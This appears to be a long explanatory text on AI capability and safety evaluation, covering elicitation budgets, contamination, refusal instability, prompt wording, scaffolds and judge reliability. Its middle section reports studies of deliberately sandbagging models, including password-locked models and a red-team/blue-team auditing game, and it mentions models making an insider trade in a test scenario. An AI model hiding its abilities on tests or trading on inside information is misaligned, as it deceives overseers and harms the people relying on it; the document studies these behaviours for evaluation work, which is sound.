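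A rising curve can look flat because each gain takes a multiple of the previous budget. If a score rises by 8 points with every tenfold increase, going from 10 million to 11 million tokens adds about a third of a point. A tester who stopped there might report a plateau, although 100 million tokens would add 8 points. The budgets on the horizontal axis should rise by equal multiples, such as 1, 10 and 100 million. A curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to ability. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits and caps on the number of turns can produce an apparent plateau.

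Token budgets need a stated counting rule. *Agent in a Bottle* gives each run ten hours and 5 million tokens, and states the hardware, the tools and the terms of internet access. It counts each output token as two tokens and each cached input token (text that the system has already processed) as a tenth of a token. Under this rule, a run with 1 million tokens of new input, 1.5 million of output and 10 million of cached input uses 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 million. If every token counted once, the same run would use 12.5 million.

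### Scores that are too high

The lower-bound argument assumes that each success came from the ability in question. In many of deep research's hacking runs with web access, OpenAI found that the model had come across crucial steps or complete answers in published accounts of the same challenge. OpenAI calls this contamination, because the model would not have such help against a new target. It recalculated the single-attempt scores without the contaminated runs:

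| Challenge level | All runs | Contaminated runs removed | Contaminated share of successes (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% | 15% |
| College | 56.8% | 39% | 51% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% | 49% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if every run counts equally. For example, if 1,000 professional-level runs include 296 successes, removing 145 of those successes leaves 151 in 855 runs, or 17.7%. If OpenAI also removed some failed runs, it must have removed more than 145 successes to reach the same figure. So at least about half of the successes at the two harder levels came from runs in which the model had found a hint or a solution.

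After the correction, the scores with and without web access were within the margin of error of each other, and OpenAI concluded that contamination accounted for most of the apparent benefit of browsing. The corrected scores may be a little too low, since the model might have solved some of those challenges without the hint. OpenAI's 12-attempt scores with browsing still include the contaminated runs. This doesn't weaken OpenAI's argument, which was that the model fell short of the high-risk threshold even on the most generous count. But anyone who quotes the 70% as a measure of hacking skill should also mention the 47% score without browsing.

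Help that a model finds online is contamination only if the same help wouldn't exist for a new problem. Browsing also helped on the virology questions, but nobody had published those questions or their answers, so the model must have found general information that a user could find too.

Some elicitation methods can inflate a score. If a model may resubmit answers and learns whether each is correct, it can solve any four-option question in at most four guesses, which is why McFadyen and colleagues excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In one experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), training on a single successful game of noughts and crosses brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves it had seen.

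### Models that hide a skill

A model sandbags when it performs below its ability on a test, whether because of training, instructions or its own choice. Sandbagging is hard to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, the tester has to compare the score with an ability that may be unknown. Researchers have therefore built models whose hidden ability they know and tried to recover that ability.

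Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well on a task when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. On programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of it, and 512 solutions did little better than four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, recovering it took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Examples from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had a different password.

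Using more examples did not make up for their poor quality. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models came to outperform Llama 7B but often remained far below their own hidden ability. The researchers say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model. A report on a fine-tuned comparison should therefore include who or what wrote the examples, how many there were and how closely they resembled the test.

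Where good examples do not exist, testers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it finds itself. This recovered most of the programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely solved the problems, which left few correct answers to reward. The method may fail in the same way on a real model that hides an ability completely.

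Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor test of prompting, since they made no special effort to make the locks resistant to it. Taylor and colleagues did make that effort. In a contest between teams of three or four people, a red team built five models and a blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The remaining three models were benign, but the red team had trained two of them to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

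In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models and judged only Cedar, which was not benign, fit to deploy. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, about as many as random guessing would.

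Prompting caused many of the blue team's mistakes. One prompt raised Oak's hacking score by 8 percentage points, which rightly made the team suspicious. But Cedar gained less from prompting than some benign models, and prompts unrelated to the task sometimes raised benign models' scores too. The team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious gain from an ordinary one. The team also misjudged a benign model that was a copy of the small, trusted model it was using for comparison, with inactive layers added to make the copy look larger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so it found the model's errors suspicious.

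The blue team got a better signal for Cedar from probes, which are simple classifiers for patterns of internal activity associated with dishonesty. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also responded to the double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration was much more effective at recovering the hidden ability, and raised Cedar above the level that the password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking task, but Taylor and colleagues tried it after the contest and found a gain of about 35 points. Since the password added only 13 points, most of that gain was probably new skill, or at least ability that the password didn't unlock. Some benign models improved by 10 points. This ambiguity matters little when estimating what a model can do after modest fine-tuning, but it is a serious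 problem when deciding whether the model had been sandbagging.

Training models to stop refusing did not recover any hidden ability. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks got worse. This result suggests that even a helpful-only model may sandbag. Earlier experiments found that this kind of training helped, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that the training examples in those experiments were closer to the test tasks.

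Some attempts to detect sandbagging look for signs in the answers themselves. Random guessing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right, so a model that gets only 10 right must be recognizing the correct answers and avoiding them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch patients who exaggerate memory problems. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models, when told to underperform, tended to favour certain answer positions instead. A model that always picks the first option will score about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, the same as random guessing. *Propensities Please* compares a model's answers with and without a note saying that high scorers will have a dangerous ability removed. A lower score with the note is good evidence of sandbagging, but the comparison would miss a model that underperforms in both conditions.

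All these results come from artificial cases. Both sandbaggers in the final contest came from the same original model, and only one blue team took part. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging trained into a model may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that arises from the model's own goals. But a model that has to reason its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its reasoning, which Cedar and Oak could not do. The evidence supports fine-tuning as a precaution but does not show that a model's score after fine-tuning reflects its full ability.

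### Deciding whether elicitation was adequate

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out what a hypothetical developer might commit to, and it includes a useful list of elicitation practices. Combined with the experiments above, it suggests five checks for a reader to make:

1. Find the budget. The report should give the number of attempts, tokens, time limits, tools and feedback for each test. Without these, the score shows only that the model can do at least this well.
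2. Look for a curve that has flattened. There should be scores for at least three budgets, each several times the one before. METR would run agents until performance starts to plateau or until the cost matches what a skilled human would charge for the same task. The cost limit gives testers a reason to stop even if the curve never levels off.
3. Check that someone read the failures. The report should say how many came from broken tasks, tool errors, refusals or a run that ended too early. The testers should also read the successes, since contamination appears there.
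4. Look for a fine-tuned comparison, made with good examples of the same kind of task and preferably starting from a helpful-only model.
5. Apply a safety margin. METR would have developers allow for ability that their tests missed, perhaps using the size of past underestimates as a guide.

For example, suppose a developer says that its model is safe to release because it solves fewer than 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 12 tasks with a budget of 100,000 tokens, 22 with 1 million and 32 with 10 million, so each tenfold increase still adds 10 tasks. A run of 10 million tokens costs $60. Another tenfold increase is affordable, since it would raise the cost to the $600 that a human expert would charge, and it might bring the total to 42. Someone who reads a sample of the failures finds that 15% are spurious, which is about 9 of the 58 that would remain. With fine-tuning, the model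 solves another 5. If all of these gains add up, the model could reach 56.

The gains may overlap, so 56 is a cautious estimate and not a prediction. But the score of 32 may be 24 tasks too low, and it is only 18 below the threshold, so it does not support the developer's claim. The claim would be much easier to believe if the model had solved 5 tasks at every budget, with no spurious failures and no gain from fine-tuning.

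Outside testers cannot make all these checks alone. Under METR's draft, the developer would tell them whether it spent at least a week of one person's time on elicitation for complex tasks, whether any training might have silently reduced a relevant ability, and whether the model does much better with a particular tool format. The developer would also disclose any signs of sandbagging it saw in training. METR lacked some of this information when it tested o1.

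Elicitation is never complete, since someone may always find a better prompt or scaffold later, so testing can't show that a model is unable to do something under any circumstances. But a release decision usually depends on a narrower claim, such as that people with a certain budget and level of skill are unlikely to get the model to do it. Testers can support that claim by trying at least as hard as those people would, and METR's draft would require them to match the realistic abilities of potential misusers. If the model genuinely succeeds above the threshold, that shows it has the ability, however incomplete the elicitation was.

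The objection is strongest for models whose weights are public. The developer cannot withdraw the model when a better scaffold appears or limit how much others spend on fine-tuning, so the safety margin has to allow for years of work by other people. A developer that keeps control of the weights can test again as methods improve and restrict access if the score rises.

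## How test wording and sampling settings change the result

Whether a model refuses can depend on details unrelated to the harm at stake, such as the phrasing of the request, the form of the answer, the developer's standing instructions and chance. A robust refusal score would stay about the same when any of these changed. Testers can check this by varying them.

### Why refusals are easy to tip

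A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how those scores become probabilities. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Raising the temperature makes lower-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. A random seed is the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so different seeds can produce different responses to the same prompt.

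Suppose that a response can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with an agreement to help, and that the refusal's score is higher by d. At temperature T, the probability of a refusal is

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

| Refusal's lead (d) | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 3.6 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 66% | 55% |
| −0.2 | 0% | 34% | 45% |

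If a new wording lowers refusal's lead over compliance by 0.4, a model that started with a lead of 4.0 behaves almost exactly as before, but one that started at 0.2 goes from always refusing at temperature 0 to never refusing. Such a small change would barely move a graded score, such as a mark out of ten for an essay, but a refusal is a yes-or-no outcome and can flip.

Real responses are less clear-cut, since a model can start to help and then stop. But the example shows why testing at temperature 0 can be misleading. The model gives the same answer every time, so it looks stable even if changing one word of the prompt would reverse the answer.

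### Inconsistent refusals

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model classified every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's responses that fall into the most common class. When asked for a copyrighted passage, one model refused 10 times, partly complied 7 times and fully complied 3 times, so the index was 10/20, or 0.50.

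As temperature rose from 0 to 1, the average index fell from 0.951 to 0.896, and the share of prompts that drew more than one class of response rose from 9.5% to 19.6%. These figures appear to come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Across all 20 settings, between 18% and 28% of prompts drew mixed responses, depending on the model. Responses at temperature 0 should be identical, and Larsen suggests that the variation there may come from tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips.

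Inconsistent grading may explain some of the mixed results, because Larsen's two judge models agreed on only 89% of the responses that both classified. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Prompts with words like "bomb" were slightly more stable than average, while prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable. The results therefore don't suggest that these models often respond inconsistently to the most dangerous requests.

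The index measures consistency rather than safety, so a model that complied all 20 times would score a perfect 1. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average index of the four models (0.965) but also the lowest refusal rate (78.5%).

Larsen also compared smaller samples with the majority verdict from all 20 responses. A single response agreed with that verdict 92.4% of the time, three responses 95.0% and ten responses 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt.

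Errors from relying on single responses go in both directions, and taking more responses per prompt doesn't change the expected average, so a refusal rate based on single responses is not necessarily wrong by 7.6 percentage points. But a single response per prompt doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose one model refuses each of 1,000 prompts 90% of the time, while another always refuses 900 of them and always answers the other 100. With one response per prompt, both score about 90%, but a persistent user could eventually get an answer to any of the 1,000 prompts from the first model, and to only 100 from the second. A majority verdict is even less useful here, because it would count the first model as refusing everything.

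### Stress testing by repetition

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers run devices under heat, vibration or high voltage until faults appear. Broadwater sends language models identical prompts many times and raises the sampling temperature. The main experiment tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in a public benchmark. Broadwater first took three responses per prompt at temperature 0, as an ordinary benchmark might. The stress test then took 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

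Two of the models looked almost equally safe on the ordinary test but not on the stress test:

| Result at temperature 0 | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 3 responses per prompt | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Harmful responses (of 9,000) | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| No explicit refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Incoherent responses | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| All failures | 19.5% | 7.8% |

The figures don't fully support Broadwater's conclusion that testing with few responses can hide large differences in reliability. The ordinary test gives one point for a safe response and half a point for a response without an explicit refusal. By that rule, Gemma's 9,000 responses would average 0.805 + 0.5 × 0.141, or about 0.88, well below the ordinary test's 0.978. Three responses per prompt should give about the same average as 100, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. Something besides the number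 of responses, perhaps the grading, must have differed between the two tests.

Even by itself, the stress test shows that the comparison depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS overall, but 4.2 times as often if only harmful responses count. If harmful responses and missing refusals count but incoherent text does not, Gemma failed 11 times as often.

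Broadwater also converts Gemma's rate into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries. That would be a fair forecast only if users sent queries like the 90 test prompts, which came from a benchmark of risky requests. Ordinary traffic would presumably produce far fewer failures.

Raising the temperature made little difference to three of the models, but GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text. At that setting a model always picks the most likely token, which can make it repeat itself, so some randomness may have helped. A higher temperature is not always a harsher test, and testers should include the temperature that the product will use.

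### Published prompts and their rewordings

Testers often reuse published prompts, which may be in a model's training data. In one well-known scenario, a model is under pressure to trade shares on inside information. Researchers compared the original prompt with 200 rewordings, running each version 100 times on several models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3 made the trade in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt but in only about 1% with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 never made the trade with much shorter versions but made it in about 30% of runs with slightly shorter ones.

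The researchers suspect that publishing the prompt created a blind spot in the newer models. But these models also did worse on rewordings of about the same length as the original, so memorized wording cannot be the whole explanation. A much shorter version may also leave out some of the pressure to make the trade. The experiment doesn't settle the cause, but it shows that testing with a single wording can mislead. A tester who used only the original prompt would conclude that Llama 3 usually agrees to insider trading, while one who used only a short version would conclude that it almost never does.

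### Answer format and instructions

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, although people rarely talk to a model that way. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds change safety scores and found that the answer format often mattered more. He tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses.

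Answering directly, the models gave the safe response 75.9% of the time. Two of the scaffolds came within a percentage point of that. With the third, called map-reduce, the rate fell to 68.6%. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part in a separate call and then combines the answers. Gringras found that the separate calls almost never included the multiple-choice options. He put the options back for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions and counted the safe responses:

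| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options probably explain most of the loss for Opus, less of it for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Even where scores recovered, the options may not be the only cause, because Gringras also told the model to consider them. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Gringras made in an earlier LessWrong post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding".

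In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options:

| Benchmark | With options | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

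The format even changed which model resisted sycophancy most often. GPT-5.2 led with options (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), while Opus led without them (75.0%, against 60.0%). A program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so some of each gap may come from the scoring. The earlier post had put the social bias gap at 16.2 points instead of 4.8. Only the multiple-choice score changed between the two versions.

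Instructions to be careful can also lower accuracy. Gringras had models review their answers in several steps and varied the instructions but not the number of steps. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the social bias questions in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss came from questions where the passage plainly gave the answer. On those, the models said the answer was unknown 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%. Strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy on the misconception questions in all six models. A developer who adds a line about bias to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) might see a similar trade-off, so a score from one system prompt may not hold for another.

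### Whether one number can summarize safety

Gringras estimated that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.5% (19.3% and 0.4% in the earlier post). Some benchmarks are harder than others, which makes the first figure less surprising. When models answered directly, they gave the safe response to 90.8% of the social bias questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions.

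Effects in opposite directions cancel, so the second figure doesn't mean that scaffolds are harmless. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average across models rose by just 0.4.

To find out whether an overall safety score would be reliable, Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient, G. It estimates how much of the difference between models' average scores would remain if testers replaced the benchmarks with others of the same kind. In a simple design with n benchmarks,

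G = V / (V + E/n)

where V is the variance between models' true averages and E is the variance that arises because models do unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. If V is 4 and E is 48, four benchmarks give G = 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. Most of the gap between two models' averages would then reflect the choice of benchmarks. With 12 benchmarks, G would rise to 0.5.

The earlier post reported a G of 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.752, and called separate reporting of each benchmark "a mathematical necessity". That claim was too strong because the data could not rule out a G of 0.752, at which about three quarters of the variance between models' averages would be real and an overall score would be quite useful. Six models and four benchmarks are too few for a precise estimate. The revised paper gives a G of 0.251 with an even wider interval, from 0.000 to 0.879,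 and says it has not proved that the true value is zero. Gringras's practical advice still holds, since nobody should base a release decision on an overall score whose reliability is unknown.

### Whether rigid scoring is to blame

Much of the case for testing several wordings comes from capability tests. In one example, labeling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy differed greatly between wordings, and Polo and colleagues (2024) proposed estimating a model's accuracy across many prompts instead of relying on one.

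Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. A scorer that expects a bare "B" may reject "The second option is correct", so a prompt that encourages full sentences can make the model seem less accurate. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared rigid scoring with scoring by a judge model that assessed the meaning of each answer.

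On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model scored the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The judge also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. A carefully built rule-based scorer for mathematics gave equally stable results, so a judge model isn't always necessary.

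The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Individual answers varied even where averages were stable. Human graders checked 300 questions across the six benchmarks and found that on 27% of them, the model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. Such changes largely cancel out in an average, but if the questions were requests for dangerous help, an attacker might need only one wording that worked.

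Hua and colleagues did not test refusals. Larsen did, using judge models instead of rigid matching, and still found inconsistent behaviour, though Larsen varied seeds and temperatures, not wording. Rigid scoring cannot explain why Gringras's review instructions changed which answers the models chose. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) looks for sensitivity inside the model by measuring how a small change to the template alters the combinations of input words that drive the output. It finds that sensitivity varies among 50 open models and appears to depend on several factors. The evidence suggests that Hua and colleagues are right about many capability averages, but that safety tests with a single wording would be insufficient even with better scoring.

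### Testing several wordings

Testers can write several variants of each request that differ in phrasing, length, tone and layout but keep the same goal, level of detail and stated purpose. Adding "for a novel", for example, changes the purpose and may change the right response. People who did not write the variants should then compare them with the original and discard any that call for a different response. Someone fluent in both languages should check translations, because a mistranslation can make a dangerous request harmless. If the safety claim covers several languages, each language should have its own score.

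Testers should then sample every variant several times, with the temperature and system prompt that the product will use. Larsen's minimum of three responses is enough for a rough verdict on each prompt, but Broadwater found that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50. The extra cost can be small. Broadwater estimates that testing a model on 225 prompts would cost about $0.06 with three responses each and $0.95 with 50. Testers should also vary the wording of harmless requests, to catch any variant that makes the model refuse indiscriminately.

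The report should give the mean across wordings, the spread and the worst result, and show whether the ranking of models holds for every wording. It should also count the requests whose outcome changed between wordings. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, points out that stable accuracy can hide unstable answers. Similarly, a model might refuse 90 of 100 requests under every wording but refuse a different 90 each time.

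Other settings belong in the report too. According to Gringras's post, government testing bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to their different token limits and methods of extracting answers.

In this invented example, testers give two models 100 harmful requests, each worded five ways, and sample ten responses to each wording from each model. The figures are refusal rates.

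| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 99% | 94% |
| Polite request | 98% | 93% |
| With typing errors | 99% | 95% |
| As a numbered list | 98% | 94% |
| Long, with background | 81% | 94% |
| **Mean** | **95%** | **94%** |
| **Worst** | **81%** | **93%** |

Model A has the higher mean and scores higher on four of the five wordings, but its worst score is 12 points lower than Model B's worst. Testing only the direct question would have shown Model A 5 points ahead and missed its weakness on the one wording where it trails.

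Which model is safer depends on how people will phrase their requests. The mean treats all five wordings as equally common. If only 2% of harmful requests are long and the rest are spread evenly over the other wordings, Model A refuses about 98% and Model B 94%. Model A refuses more than Model B until long requests make up about 26% of the total. But attackers who can try different wordings will find the long one and keep using it, and Model B is safer against them.

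The worst result can only get lower as testers add wordings, so the worst of five is not comparable with the worst of fifty. It also tends to be lower than its true value, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. Testers should therefore run the worst wording again and report both results. If Model A refuses 82% of the long requests the second time, the weakness is real, but if it refuses 97%, the first result was probably a fluke or a fault in the test.

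## Whether the scorer can be trusted

Every refusal rate and attack success rate depends on a judge, which is the person, program or language model that classifies each response. Errors by the judge can change a score even when the model's behaviour has stayed the same. Rewording the requests and sampling more responses won't expose such errors if the same judge grades everything.

### How a response becomes a number

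The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that". It always gives the same result on the same text, but it ignores meaning. If a model refuses by replying "Let's talk about something else", the rule may record a successful attack. Keyword rules can also undercount unsafe responses. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested a keyword detector that labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

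A classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text can recognize harm in unfamiliar words, but it may fail on text very different from its examples. A language-model judge is usually a general-purpose model that receives the request, the response and a rubric defining harm, and returns a verdict. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organizations measure AI. Human raters are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree, but their labels are the usual standard for checking the other methods.

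The choice between these methods can determine the result. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model large sets of prepared attacks and counts the successes. Most of Garak's built-in evaluators are keyword or pattern rules. The researchers regraded responses from three models with a language-model judge. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six.

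To find out which method was right, Erez and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. The table shows how often each method agreed with it:

| Attack category | Garak's evaluator | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2% | 94% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 95% |
| Leak replay | 88% | 79% |
| All 22 unstable categories | 72% | 89% |

One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with the reference on 93% of them. The reference is good but imperfect, and two language models may share mistakes that make the judge look better than it is. Shared mistakes could hardly explain the gap on malware, though. Garak's evaluator did better in four of the 22 categories, so replacing a rule with a language model isn't always an improvement. Cost is a weak reason to keep a bad rule, because using the language-model judge throughout added only about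 $5 to a scan that cost about $15.

### What counts as harmful

Even a careful human rater needs a definition of harm. The simplest scheme labels each response as harmful or not. A graded scale keeps more information, but someone still has to choose a cut-off to turn the grades into a rate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 and above as harmful. Level 3 covers partial help with significant caveats or incomplete instructions. If 20 of 100 responses score 3 and another 10 score 4 or 5, the harmful rate is 30% with this cut-off but 10% with a cut-off of 4.

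A definition of harmfulness may also measure either the model's willingness to help or the usefulness of its help. Schwinn and colleagues measured willingness, so their raters could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. By contrast, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) uses a rubric under which a harmful response must contain specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. A confident but useless recipe for a nerve agent would be harmful under the first definition but arguably not under the second.

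A model's willingness to comply is the better measure of whether refusal training held, but the usefulness of its answers is closer to the actual danger. Usefulness is harder to judge, because the judge needs to know whether the instructions would work. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier research in which a large share of supposed jailbreaks were made up or practically useless. A rate based on willingness can therefore overstate how much help an attacker would get.

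Judges may apply different definitions even when they receive the same instructions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge GPT-4o mini's answers to questions that included requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. A larger sample would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about policy.

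### Rewording the judge's instructions

Zhang tested whether the wording of a judge's instructions matters when the definition of harm stays the same. Six models each responded once to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 prompts that used the same rubric. Half of the prompts told it to assess the response claim by claim, and the rest asked for an overall verdict. Half of each group also gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

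| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

The last column compares prompts with the same structure and framing. For example, one prompt described the judge as "an expert in AI safety assessment" and another as "a seasoned content safety specialist". Both instructed the judge to assess individual claims, but DeepSeek's harmful rate was 13.3% with the first and 33.3% with the second. A developer who switched from the second prompt to the first between two tests could report a 20-point improvement in a model that had not changed.

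DeepSeek had the highest harmful rate under all 12 judge prompts. MiniMax had the lowest or joint lowest, but when Zhang repeatedly redrew the set of requests at random, the order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 depended on the prompt in about half of the draws. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet depended on it in 84% of draws. Changing the judge prompt can therefore leave large differences between models in place, but it often changes the order of models with similar rates. Claude Sonnet also judged its own responses, which is another reason for caution about its place in the ranking.

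Most of the instability came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and none for harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could move the overall rate by about 10 points, while the other six categories together could move it by less than 3. Zhang suggests that the copyright responses were themselves ambiguous, for instance when a model paraphrased a protected text.

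This is partly reassuring for anyone who cares mainly about weapons. But a swing of 4.3 points is large relative to the average harmful rate for chemical and biological requests, which was only 5.5%. A developer that has promised to keep this rate below 5% might pass or fail depending on the wording of the judge's prompt.

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the prompts give different results but not which result is right. The strictest prompt may have caught harm that the others missed, or it may have flagged harmless text. Averaging the 12 results wouldn't settle this, because most of them could be wrong in the same direction.

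Zhang also tried three judge models. GLM-5 gave higher harmful rates on average (14.2%) than Claude Sonnet (7.9%) or MiniMax (8.6%). However, GLM-5 received all the prompts with the third wording, which also produced the highest rates when Claude Sonnet was the judge. GLM-5's higher average may come largely from the prompts.

### Checking judges against people

Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for four open models' responses to 100 HarmBench requests. They made the requests in five ways, from asking directly to using automated attacks that search for text that will overcome a refusal. They then compared the labels with the verdicts of four published safety judges. On a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and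 58% of the time on those from a larger Gemma model.

Moving the cut-off would not have helped much. For one judge, Schwinn and colleagues calculated how often a harmful response received a higher score than a harmless one. On Llama's responses, this happened 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scoring would give 50%.

These results are worse than a typical evaluation would give because, to save labour, the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge should get right. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would label every response in the balanced subset harmful and score exactly 50%, even if it were right about 95% of all responses. The researchers also could not measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

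Judges can do much better on other material. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports that its judge and a human annotator agreed closely on which of 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two were unsafe. Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample included extra unsafe responses but was not limited to ones that a judge had flagged. This result doesn't show that the judge can handle the garbled text that some automated attacks produce.

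The study by Schwinn and colleagues is more informative about false alarms. StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 responses, but human raters judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, so most of the flags were wrong. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.

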